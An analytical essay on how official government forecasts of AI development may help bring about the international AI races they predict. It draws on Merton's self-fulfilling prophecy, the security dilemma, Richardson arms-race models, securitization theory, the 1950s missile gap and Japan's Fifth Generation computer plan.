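# When government AI forecasts help bring about the races they predict

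## How forecasting a race can help to cause one

Governments commission forecasts of how artificial intelligence (AI) will develop and how far rival states will get with it. Many of these forecasts present AI as a contest between states, which can help to cause one. Suppose analysts in state A predict that state B is about to rush for the lead. A's legislature responds by voting more money for laboratories and data centres. Officials in B, who had planned a modest programme, read about the vote, conclude that A means to get ahead of them, and begin the rush that A's analysts predicted. The analysts look well informed, but B would have moved more slowly without their forecast.

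The same events could also have happened if B had decided to sprint before anyone in A wrote the forecast, and A's analysts had found out. In both cases, an outsider sees a prediction, then a larger budget, then a race. Sociologists and scholars of international relations have worked for decades on how to tell such cases apart, mostly in relation to banks, classrooms and battleships.

### Forecasts, races and ordinary competition

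An official forecast is a government-commissioned statement about how AI, or a rival's AI, will develop. Intelligence estimates and national commission reports are the usual examples. A scenario exercise describes several possible futures without claiming that any one of them will happen. Someone who believes a forecast has a reason to act on it at once, but a reader of scenarios must first choose among them. The effect of a scenario exercise therefore depends on whether ministers pick out the most alarming scenario and treat it as a prediction.

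A government plan sets out what the government intends to do. If it includes dated targets, such as world leadership in AI by a certain year, it also counts as an official forecast, because it describes where that country's AI will stand. Foreign analysts may well read it that way even if its main purpose was to spur the government's own ministries into action.

An AI race is a contest in which states speed up AI work because they fear that a rival will get ahead. Ordinary economic competition is broader. Firms and governments invest in AI to earn money or improve services, and much of that investment would continue without a foreign rival. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* (2025), Leicht suggests that the contest between China and the United States could still turn out more like the one between the phone makers Huawei and Apple than the one between the fighter aircraft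 makers Lockheed Martin and Chengdu.

The forecasts repeatedly use a few technical terms. Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI systems. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as capable people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human, although since September 2026 the US administration has also used the word for AI of every kind. Some forecasters expect that the first state to reach such systems will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let it dominate all rivals.

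### Predictions that alter what they predict

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Merton (1948) named the idea that a prediction can make itself come true. He described an imaginary bank in 1932 that is sound but rumoured to be insolvent. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, and because no bank keeps enough cash to repay everyone at once, the withdrawals ruin it. In his second example, which closely resembles an arms race, people in two nations believe that war between them is inevitable. Each side answers the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, the stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. Merton added that the mistake persists, in what he called a "reign of error", because the prophet will point to the outcome as proof of having been right all along.

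Merton's definition of a self-fulfilling prophecy requires the belief to be false at the start. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, illustrates the problem with this condition using the example of police who attack an unruly crowd that then fights back. It may be impossible to say whether the crowd was peaceable beforehand, but one can still ask whether it would have gone home if the police had held off. Biggs bases his definition on that counterfactual. Similarly, a self-fulfilling forecast is one that changes behaviour in a way that makes it truer than it would otherwise have been. This definition includes forecasts that were already partly right, which are probably the usual case among states that distrust each other.

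Biggs describes the process as a sequence in which X believes that Y has some property, X acts on the belief, and Y acquires the property because of that action. He also requires that at least some of those involved mistake this sequence for an innocent one, in which Y already had the property, X noticed it, and Y would have shown it whatever X believed. He thinks the mistake is reasonable because beliefs very often do follow the facts.

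Bank runs reflected banks' actual condition more often than Merton's parable suggests. Biggs reviews statistical work on American banks before federal deposit insurance. In the panic of 1893, runs apparently forced sound banks to suspend withdrawals for a time. But the banks that failed in the 1930s, including those in the Chicago panic of 1932, had already been measurably weaker than the survivors. Solvent banks mostly survived because their large depositors knew the true state of the banks' finances and kept their money there. If states resemble these depositors, a mistaken forecast should do the most damage where each government knows little about what the other is doing, and little damage where it can check.

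Biggs offers two reasons why people might hold a false belief, and both fit security agencies well. First, one kind of error may do much more harm than the other. Depositors who needlessly withdraw their money from a bank lose an afternoon, but they lose all their savings if they wrongly leave it there. Similarly, for an analyst, missing a rival's sprint is worse than raising a false alarm. Second, someone may gain from the belief, as a politician may gain from a quarrel with a foreign state.

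A forecast can also be self-defeating, meaning that it changes behaviour in a way that makes it less true. Merton mentioned this "suicidal prophecy" only in a footnote. Many official documents on AI contain such a forecast, a warning that the country will fall behind unless it spends more. If the legislature approves the money and the country keeps pace, the warning has defeated itself. But the same spending may alarm a rival, so a report whose warning is self-defeating can still help cause the race it predicts.

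Houghton's (2009) *The Role of Self-Fulfilling and Self-Negating Prophecies in International Relations* extends the idea from single predictions to whole theories. He argues that the democratic peace, the theory that democracies do not fight each other, and the commercial peace, the theory that trading partners do not, have a self-fulfilling character that depends on what the relevant actors make of them. He regards the "clash of civilizations" as self-negating at the time of writing but thinks it could become self-fulfilling later. On this view, a belief that great powers must race for AI could become harmful without any change in the technology, because enough officials came to share it.

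### The security dilemma

Fear alone can lead Merton's two nations to arm, even if neither has aggressive intentions. John Herz called this the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). Groups with no authority above them fear attack and gather power to protect themselves, which makes others feel less secure and prepare for the worst in turn. Jervis (1978) observes in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone except burglars. States rarely have such a harmless option. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also seize German colonies and stop German trade.

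Jervis uses Rousseau's stag hunt to explain how a forecast can help cause what it predicts, though he does not use the word "forecast". Several hunters can catch a stag if all of them stay at their posts, and each prefers stag to rabbit. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the rest get nothing. A hunter who says he suspects the others will leave makes them fear that he will. That gives them a reason to leave first, which gives him more reason to leave, even if his suspicion had no basis at first.

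An official paper's omissions can matter as much as its predictions. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on building a railway towards Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. In it, W. G. Nicholson compared what would happen if Britain built alone, Russia built alone, or both built, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered the outcome in which neither built, and Jervis remarks that this omission strongly biased the analysis.

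### How much of a mistaken forecast comes true

Lewis Fry Richardson, a Quaker physicist who began to write down equations for the causes of war while he served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, gave the action and reaction a mathematical form. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, sets out the pair of equations, in which x and y are the arms of the two countries and each line gives a rate of change over time:

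dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The terms ky and lx represent each side's reaction to the other's arms. The terms ax and by represent what Richardson called fatigue, the drag on each side from the burden of its own arms. The constants g and h represent grievances that would lead a country to arm even against an unarmed neighbour. Spending settles where both rates of change are zero.

A simplified version shows the effect of a forecasting error. Suppose each side spends 10 plus half of what it expects the other to spend. If both forecast correctly, both settle at 20, because 10 plus half of 20 is 20. Now suppose A's analysts always overestimate B's spending by 20, while B's analysts forecast A's spending correctly. A then spends x = 10 + ½(y + 20), and B spends y = 10 + ½x, so A spends 33.3 and B spends 26.7. A's error has caused B to spend 6.7 more than it otherwise would have,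 which is a third of the amount by which A overestimated.

The path there takes a few years if each side goes by what the other spent the year before:

| Year | A, lasting error | B, lasting error | A, one-year error | B, one-year error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 20 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 25 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 25 | 22.5 | 20 |
| 4 | 32.5 | 26.3 | 20 | 21.3 |
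| In the end | 33.3 | 26.7 | 20 | 20 |

The effect of a single mistake fades, because each country responds to the other's last change with one half as large, and both return to 20. The effect lasts only if the error persists, which in practice means that an institution keeps issuing the same overestimate or the public still believes an old one after analysts have dropped it. The best-known possible example is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union led in missiles.

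The share of the error that comes true depends on how strongly the two sides react. If each responds to a fraction r of the other's expected spending, the share is r² divided by (1 − r²). At r = 0.2 it is about 4 per cent, which is hardly worth worrying about, but at 0.7 it is 96 per cent. At 1 or above, spending never settles, and the countries race even if neither makes an error. Mutual error is worse. If B also overestimates A by 20, both settle at 40, which is what each had wrongly expected the other to spend at the outset.

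Nobody has a reliable value of r for AI, and military history is of limited help. Smith reports that most surveys of the statistical work find little evidence for stable equations of Richardson's type. India and Pakistan appeared to fit such equations between 1962 and 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both went nuclear. Richardson himself said that the equations describe what people would do "if they did not stop to think". Smith also stresses an identification problem. Two countries' budgets can rise together because each reacts to the other, but also because of arms industries at home or because both fear a third country. In the worked example, an observer who sees B at 26.7 cannot tell from that number that 20 came from the underlying rivalry and 6.7 from a mistake in A.

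### When a change of belief starts a race

In Richardson's model, a forecast changes the level of spending by degrees, but a forecast can also change a yes-or-no decision. Suppose A and B each choose whether to race or hold back, with payoffs ranked as in a stag hunt. The first number in each pair is A's payoff.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

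A and B each get 4 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If A thinks B will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 4p to A on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Holding back is therefore better for A only if p is above two-thirds. At p = 0.8, holding back is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8. If an official forecast lowers A's estimate to 0.6, holding back is worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so A races. B sees this and races too, and each gets 2 instead of 4. The forecast need not be alarmist to have this effect, since at 0.6 A's analysts still think B is more likely than not to hold back.

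If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then worth 2 + 3p, which exceeds 4p for every possible p. A races whatever it believes about B, so a forecast that changes this belief doesn't change what A does. Much of the disagreement about official forecasts is about which of these games states are playing. People who call the forecasts harmless usually assume, often without saying so, that each state would want the lead even if it were certain of the other's restraint. Jervis notes that when the players expect to meet again indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma starts to resemble a stag hunt, because each can make its restraint depend on the other's. AI budgets come up for renewal every year, so the single-round version probably understates the role of belief.

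A forecast may also change the payoffs. Jervis thinks the security dilemma is driven above all by the fear of being exploited, which means holding back while the other side does not. He recalls that advocates of a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb foresaw near-certain catastrophe if the Russians got it first. Predictions that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage are the same kind of argument. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −4, A needs to be about 86 per cent sure that B will hold back before restraint makes sense. If A was only 80 per cent sure, it would start to race even though its opinion of B's intentions had not changed. Lower stakes make restraint easier. If the payoff is 1, A can hold back whenever it thinks B is more likely than not to do the same.

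### Making AI a matter of survival

The models rest on the assumption that a state acts on what its analysts write. Governments ignore most reports, and securitization theory is one attempt to explain why they act on a few. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde developed the theory in the 1990s. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts exceptional measures. The theory has four main parts: a speaker, an object under threat (usually the nation), an audience, and measures that ordinary politics would not allow, such as secrecy or emergency spending. The speaker can succeed without being right about the danger, as long as the audience is persuaded.

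Securitization theory is weakest in its account of the audience. Buzan and his colleagues held that an issue becomes securitized only when the audience accepts it as such, but Thierry Balzacq, Sarah Léonard and Jan Ruzicka show in *'Securitization' revisited* that the original theory hardly explained what acceptance consists of or how a researcher would recognise it. Audiences can also disagree. In 2003 Tony Blair failed to win over British public opinion on the invasion of Iraq but still obtained the vote he needed from Parliament. A speech that describes AI as a struggle for survival therefore shows an attempt to securitize AI but does not prove that it succeeded. Some scholars treat a change of policy as the sign of success. This is a better test, but policies change gradually and for many reasons at once.

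Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They found two ways of talking about AI. In one, speakers name an adversary and demand urgent action. In the other, they treat AI as a source of diffuse risks for regulators to manage. President Biden's 2023 executive order mainly used the second. So a government can treat AI as a serious danger without naming a rival state or predicting a race. Because the study only codes language, it cannot show which texts affected budgets.

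*Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews 62 academic publications that use the phrase "AI cold war", along with major policy documents. It separates "AI cold war" and "AI arms race", which cast the other state as a threat that calls for exceptional measures, from milder terms such as "AI competition" and "AI race". Its "arms race" is therefore the closer match for a race driven by fear. Critics in this literature object that the narrative exaggerates Chinese capabilities, that it serves technology firms and defence contractors, and that securitization in each country feeds securitization in the other. Some fear a self-fulfilling prophecy that ends in actual war. For the Chinese side of this mutual securitization, He and Heeks cite Jinghan Zeng's work, in which the central government securitizes AI to mobilise local authorities and firms.

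The charge of exaggeration now looks only partly right. One source in the review counted 61 notable American AI models and 15 Chinese ones, but in early 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that performed on a par with some of the leading American systems. The charge of mutual reinforcement is harder to assess, because a review of this kind shows that many scholars consider the loop plausible but does not trace a particular document to a particular decision in Beijing.

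Leicht is more specific about the mechanism, at least inside one country. He was responding to a series of essays that treated the takeover of advanced AI by national security agencies as a foregone conclusion. He argues that some of the people who predict it stand to gain. Large developers could shut out newcomers, contractors could win long-lasting contracts, and safety advocates could find a message that a Republican administration would listen to. Many others have no such interest but want to be ready, so they rewrite their proposals in the language of security. Money and draft policies then move in the predicted direction. To show that this was not inevitable, he notes that Pentagon spending on AI was still small and that President Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build compute, almost entirely in civilian terms. Leicht provides no measurements to support his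 argument, and he concedes that the security stakes may be higher than he thinks. The process he describes also doesn't require a foreign government's involvement, so it would explain how a country comes to treat AI as a weapon but not whether a rival responds.

### Three channels and four questions

A forecast can affect a rival through budgets, export controls or rhetoric. Budgets are the most visible and the most ambiguous, since money for AI research may serve an army or a hospital. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* (2026) reports that the US Department of Defense's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, while companies such as Palantir and Scale AI warned of Chinese spending. Export controls are legal limits on selling specified goods or technology abroad, and for AI they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines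 that make them. Unlike budgets and rhetoric, they fit a pattern Biggs describes, in which a prophecy comes true even though the target never accepts or hears of it, because the believer's action changes the target's incentives. A country that can no longer buy chips has a reason to make its own, whatever it thinks of the forecast behind the ban.

The US government's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by stating that the country is in a race for global dominance in AI. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai that summer complained that the plan made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The forecast may have shifted a debate inside the rival state, a smaller effect than prompting a new budget and much harder to measure.

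Four questions, taken together, make up a causal test for any particular forecast.

1. Was the race absent or weaker before the forecast appeared? Budgets, laws and official statements from the preceding years are the evidence.
2. Did the forecast shape a decision? A citation in a speech counts for little. A recommendation that turns up in a statute soon afterwards counts for more, and so does testimony from those who took the decision.
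3. Did the rival notice? Translations, official replies and internal discussion can show this.
4. Did the rival do more than it would have done anyway? This is Biggs's counterfactual. It decides the matter, and the evidence for it is nearly always the thinnest.

Merton thought that history sometimes provides a natural test of whether a belief caused the behaviour it predicted. White trade unionists in his day excluded Black workers, saying they were strikebreakers. Where unions admitted them, strikebreaking by Black workers virtually disappeared, so the exclusion had produced the behaviour used to justify it. Relations between great powers seldom allow such a clear comparison. The next best evidence is timing and the conduct of countries that faced the same technology without the same forecast.

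Each alternative explanation has a different test. If analysts correctly reported a race already under way, the rival's decisions should predate the forecast, and its later records should confirm the analysts' account. A forecast can still add to a race that is already under way. In the arithmetic above, a true rivalry accounted for 20 of B's spending and A's error for the rest. Even a correct warning can speed up a race by provoking a response that the rival then answers.

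A single event, such as a technical breakthrough, can produce both the forecast and the race without the forecast contributing to the race. If a new AI system astonishes everyone, analysts will predict a race and governments will start spending in the same months. When states with no part in the rivalry and no particular interest in the forecast raise their budgets just as fast, the breakthrough was probably the main cause.

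Lobbyists can use a forecast to justify policies they want for other reasons. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate that limits on innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a Californian bill on safety testing, ran a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and warned that the bill would let China take the lead. Transformer also describes people citing the same race in support of opposite policies. Some wanted to deny China advanced chips, while others, including Nvidia, wanted to sell American technology as widely as possible. Since both sides cited the race, belief in it can hardly have determined which policy they chose. (The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is one of the foundations it describes as having shaped American thinking on China.)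 Even so, citing an official forecast may help a lobbyist win a vote that would otherwise have failed, in which case the forecast contributed to the result. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind the article, calls the race for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction" because repeating it could make it true.

A rival's apparent response to a forecast may come from plans made earlier, an explanation that is often the easiest to overlook. Large programmes take years to draft, and ministries tend to cite new foreign threats to justify spending they already wanted. A plan published six months after a forecast may have existed as a draft for two years, in which case the forecast gave it at most a stated justification.

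## The missile gap: American estimates of Soviet missiles, 1957 to 1961

In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), far more than the United States. Politicians and journalists called the expected Soviet lead the missile gap. But in September 1961 the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 25 launchers that could fire at American targets. The United States had about forty ICBMs at the time. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more than 1,500 and had overtaken the United States. The forecast was badly wrong about 1961 but fits the following decade much better, which raises the possibility that it helped bring about the Soviet buildup.

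### What the analysts predicted

The agencies set out their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates, secret papers in which any agency could record its dissent. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Two months later, according to briefing notes in the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles* (1957), the agencies moved their forecast for the first ten operational Soviet ICBMs from 1960–61 to between mid-1958 and mid-1959. In the full estimate, the CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), they judged that the Soviet Union could probably have 100 about a year after the first ten, and 500 after two or at most three years. The Joint Staff's intelligence deputy objected that the ICBM test programme had not really begun, because the first two launches from the new range had mainly tested satellite rockets. The Army's intelligence chief expected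 a shorter-range missile at first.

The agencies repeated the figure of 500 in August 1958 in *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, since published by the US State Department's Office of the Historian. They explained in a footnote that they had chosen the numbers arbitrarily to give some measure of Soviet production capacity, not to describe Soviet plans. They also admitted that they had no direct evidence of preparations to produce or deploy the missile. The figure was closer to a scenario than to a forecast, but a reader who skipped the footnote could have mistaken it for a forecast.

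A panel of outside experts chaired by H. Rowan Gaither had already given the National Security Council a starker warning on 7 November 1957. The panel's task grew out of a study of civil defence and fallout shelters, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, but its report covered nuclear strategy as a whole. The report, later reprinted as the Joint Committee on Defense Production's *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (1957), warned that by 1959 Strategic Air Command's bombers might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet ICBMs, and called the next two years critical. According to a press report in the CIA's files, the panel wanted $19 billion more for weapons and $25 billion for civil defence over five years, and newspapers learned its main points at the time.

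By February 1960 the agencies saw no sign of a Soviet crash programme, but the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (1960) still predicted 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. The agencies based this partly on calculations of how many missiles Soviet planners would need for purposes such as destroying American bomber bases. In August they decided that such calculations depended too heavily on their assumptions to be reliable. They still had not positively identified a single operational launching site. The Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* set out three illustrative Soviet programmes instead, and most of the agencies backed one of them. The CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) give the matching figures for mid-1961.

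| Estimate | Whose view | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBMs, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | Majority | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| February 1960 | Air Force | 185 | 640 |
| August 1960 | CIA | 150 | 400 |
| August 1960 | Air Force | 200 | 700 |
| August 1960 | Army and Navy | 50 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Majority | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| September 1961 | Air Force | about 50 | about 250 |

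The Air Force, which would operate the American ICBMs, gave the highest long-range figures every time. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest in August 1960. Self-interest could explain both the high and the low figures, but the Army also had the better argument. Its intelligence chief said that the failure to find missile sites was evidence, and that ignoring it led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

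American analysts filled gaps in their knowledge of Soviet missile production with what they knew about their own country. The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022) traces predictions of 500 Soviet missiles a year to extrapolations from American industrial capacity. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting about his rockets.

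New evidence, much of it from reconnaissance satellites, settled the matter in September 1961. In the Office of the Historian's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), the agencies wrote that the first Soviet ICBM was probably too cumbersome to deploy in large numbers. They inferred that Soviet leaders had decided in about 1958 to build only a few while engineers developed a smaller successor. Most Soviet missiles could reach Europe but not America.

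### From the forecast to a thousand Minuteman missiles

John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. In the WGBH interview *Robert McNamara gaining defense expertise*, McNamara, who became Kennedy's Secretary of Defense, recalled the issue's prominence and said he had understood only later that the Air Force and the CIA had different estimates. Kennedy won so narrowly that almost any issue could have decided the election, but nobody can show that the missile gap did.

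American spending on strategic forces roughly followed the forecast. It peaked at $11.2 billion in fiscal 1962, which began in July 1961, before the agencies corrected their estimates. It then fell to $6.8 billion in fiscal 1966. These figures come from a *Fortune* article by Richard Whalen, preserved in the CIA's *Systems of Nuclear Defense* (1967).

The Minuteman, a small ICBM kept in an underground silo, is harder to attribute to the forecast. The first Minuteman missiles entered service in late 1962, a year after the agencies had withdrawn their forecast, so the Kennedy and Johnson administrations deployed all of them knowing that the Soviet Union was behind. By the time of McNamara's speech *Mutual Deterrence* (1967), the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles, along with 656 missiles on submarines.

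McNamara explained that a planner must assume the "worst plausible case". He conceded in the same speech that in 1961 he had seen no evidence that the Soviet Union meant to use its full capacity to build missiles, and that with better information the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal. He was guarding against Soviet capacity, which the arbitrary figures of 1958 had measured. The Air Force's demands also mattered. In a popular history, Gresham describes a push by Strategic Air Command for 10,000 Minuteman missiles, which could make 1,000 seem restrained. The missile gap probably helped to start the build-up and made it politically awkward to stop, but it cannot explain all of it.

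### Why the Soviet Union built so many

The Soviet force was still small two years after the correction. American analysts estimated that it had 105 to 120 operational launchers in October 1963, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* (1972) put the count at 1,527 by October 1972.

American intelligence officers had foreseen one reason for this growth. In February 1960 they wrote that the hardened missile sites planned for the years after 1961 would cause a "steep increase" in Soviet requirements, since an attacker needs more missiles to destroy a silo than an exposed base. The CIA's own history, *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72*, refers to the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or exceed American deployments. The choice of missile also suggests that they were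 responding to the American force. In 1963 Khrushchev chose a light missile called the UR-100, which became the most numerous in the Soviet force. *UR-100*, an article on the military-history website Military Review, calls it the "Soviet Minuteman". The Soviet documents quoted there, including a Central Committee letter of 23 March 1963 about the draft decision, are better evidence of why Khrushchev preferred one designer's missile to another's than of why his successors ordered so many.

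The date of that letter also fits another explanation. In October 1962 Khrushchev had withdrawn his missiles from Cuba under American pressure, and his humiliated government might well have resolved never to be so weak again. Whalen dated the Soviet surge from the crisis. By his figures, the Soviet force, including missiles at sea, grew from fewer than 75 missiles then to 470 in October 1966. American analysts also described 1962 as a year of reappraisal and new missile decisions in Moscow. However, the crisis and the American build-up are not fully separate causes. Whalen thought Khrushchev had acted in Cuba before he had the long-range weapons to back him up. If Khrushchev sent the missiles partly to make up for a shortage of ICBMs, the American lead helped cause the crisis.

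Some of the build-up began too early for either explanation. Soviet workers had started on several launch complexes before December 1961. The agencies estimated that the second generation of missiles went into urgent development in about 1958, and they thought Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred launchers all along. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* describes how Khrushchev began to reorganise his forces in 1956. The Soviet Union would therefore have built a substantial force even if nobody in Washington had predicted a gap. It is less clear whether it would have built 1,500 missiles, a number that also depended partly on domestic politics. The leaders who overthrew Khrushchev in 1964 abandoned his attempt to hold down military spending. The American archives on this subject are much fuller than the Soviet ones, so most of the evidence about Soviet motives is what American analysts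 inferred at the time.

### McNamara and Wohlstetter

McNamara gave the best-known statement of the view that each side's weapons produce the other's, which he called a nuclear "action-reaction phenomenon". In a September 1967 speech, summarised in the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), he said that if the United States built a heavy system to shoot down Soviet missiles, the Soviet Union would build enough extra missiles to cancel the advantage. He then announced a lighter system directed at China. If he was right about offensive missiles too, the American overestimates of 1957 to 1960 could have encouraged the United States to build Minuteman missiles and so led the Soviet Union to build more of its own, making the estimates partly true.

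Albert Wohlstetter, a nuclear strategist, disputed the belief that American officials always overestimate the Soviet Union, build too much and so race against themselves. He published his findings in 1974 and restated them in a 1976 essay, collected in *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009). Wohlstetter compared the long-range predictions of Soviet missiles and bombers that Secretaries of Defense gave Congress between 1962 and 1972 with what the Soviet Union deployed. Most of the predictions were ranges. Of 51 predictions, the middle of the range was too high in only two, and the top of the range reached the true figure in only nine.

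The errors were larger than they looked, because each predicted total included missiles that analysts could already see. When Wohlstetter excluded silos that were finished or under construction, the predicted additions averaged about a third of the actual ones. He suspected that officials were overcorrecting for their earlier embarrassment. In January 1964 McNamara reminded Congress of the inflated forecasts from the missile-gap years and urged caution about his new forecast for 1967, which turned out to be 120 silos too low.

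Wohlstetter's count starts in 1962, just after the worst overestimates, and covers the number of missiles but not their quality. Pavel Podvig, summarising his research in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), found that in the 1970s Americans seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do. A critic in The New York Review of Books replied to Wohlstetter that officials had usually exaggerated the threat by treating the worst case as the probable one. But the CIA's historians agree with Wohlstetter about the number of launchers. They found that the estimates of the 1960s were too low by about as much as the earlier ones had been too high.

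If Wohlstetter is right, exaggerated forecasts cannot have kept the race going after 1962, because the official forecasts were too low. The Soviet Union may still have been reacting to American missiles, as McNamara claimed. Analysts who underestimated how strongly Moscow would respond to 1,000 Minuteman missiles would have forecast too few Soviet missiles, and the CIA's historians give roughly that explanation.

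### The forecast as a cause

The causal test gives a mixed result for the missile gap. The forecast did not create the race, since Soviet engineers had begun work on their ICBM test range in 1955 and the United States was already developing missiles. But it influenced an election campaign and probably a budget. Soviet leaders could not read the secret estimates, but they could follow the campaign, and American analysts assumed that Soviet leaders could work out American missile plans fairly accurately from open sources. It is hard to show that the Soviet Union built more missiles as a result. The American build-up probably enlarged the Soviet one, but the forecast explains only part of the American build-up, which in turn explains only part of the Soviet one. The forecast's effect on the Soviet build-up was therefore probably modest.

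Even this much is possible only because missiles are easy to count. A silo takes many months to build and shows up in satellite photographs. Wohlstetter chose his 51 predictions because each named a quantity and a date, and because Americans could later measure the result reliably. Few predictions about AI meet these conditions. Analysts can count chips and data centres, but they have no agreed unit for the capability of the software that runs on them. The American government has also declassified its estimates of Soviet missiles, which included named dissents. The equivalent papers on AI are mostly still secret in Washington, and more so in Beijing.

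*Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*, a 2022 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, draws a lesson for AI from the missile gap and the atomic bomb. It argues that in both cases American experts raced against a rival who was not racing. Many of the scientists who pressed for the bomb feared a German one, but Germany had decided in June 1942 against a crash programme. The article recommends better intelligence and scepticism towards alarmists, without complacency. It also cites the AI researcher Missy Cummings, who warns that a country can easily fake progress in AI and so lead others to chase abilities that nobody has; Khrushchev's boasts had a similar effect.

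Following the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, the article wrongly gives the 1961 estimate as exactly four Soviet ICBMs. The declassified September text gives 10 to 25 launchers. The larger weakness is that the article shows a wasteful American rush to build missiles but does not trace a Soviet response. Its causal case about the bomb is stronger, since Soviet spies stole secrets from the American project and the Soviet Union built its own weapon sooner.

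The article also said in 2022 that the United States and its allies led in chips, influential research and talent, and had no need to panic about an "AI gap" with China. Reassuring judgements about a rival, like this one, can be as wrong as alarming ones. In 1965 McNamara said that Soviet leaders had decided they had lost the race in numbers and were not trying to compete. Two years later, according to Whalen, Pentagon officials were no longer sure this was true.

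## Japan's Fifth Generation computer plan and the Western response, 1981 to 1993

The first international AI race began with a government's public forecast of its own success, whereas the missile gap grew out of secret American estimates of another country's weapons. In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) invited foreign observers to a conference in Tokyo and announced a ten-year plan for a "fifth generation" of computers with something like human intelligence. Within about two years the American and British governments had approved large programmes of their own. Officials in both countries cited Japan when they asked for the money, although some of them had wanted it before the conference.

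### What MITI announced

Engineers defined earlier generations of computers by their parts, from vacuum tubes to single-chip processors. MITI also wanted to change how computers worked. An ordinary computer of the time carried out one instruction after another. The new machines would store facts and rules and draw conclusions from them, a method called logic programming. From the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and the rule that a parent's mother is a grandmother, such a machine can conclude that Anna is Carla's grandmother. Each such step is a logical inference, and useful problems need enormous numbers of them, so the planners wanted many processors to work in parallel. They aimed for at least 100 million inferences a second, compared with about 100,000 on a typical workstation.

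The planners hoped that these computers would raise productivity in small firms, save energy, support an ageing population and translate between languages. *Policy-Making in Information Technology* (Keliher, 1987), a doctoral thesis based largely on interviews with British officials and industrialists, describes how differently people saw the project in Japan and abroad. In Japan, its promoters presented it as academic research for the good of mankind and were keen to recruit foreign academics. Foreign computer specialists saw a bid for industrial leadership and suspected that Japan wanted to exploit their ideas. They had some reason to take the forecast seriously, because a Japanese chip programme begun in 1975 had already helped make the country a leading producer of memory chips.

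Keliher puts the planned cost at about £700 million over ten years. The project eventually cost a little over ¥50 billion (roughly $400 million at 1992 exchange rates), about a third of the plan. Foreign governments were therefore responding to a much larger programme than the one Japan carried out.

### Strategic Computing and MCC

The main American response came from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds risky research for the Pentagon. Its Strategic Computing programme, begun in 1983, was meant to advance chips, parallel computers and AI together. DARPA commissioned a history of the programme but stopped funding the work before the historians had finished. The resulting book, *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), traces the idea to Robert Kahn, who became head of DARPA's computing office in 1979 on condition that its budget would grow. Kahn thought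 that the cuts of the 1970s had left the field underfunded and that several technologies were ready for rapid progress. He gained another argument two years later, when Japan announced its plan.

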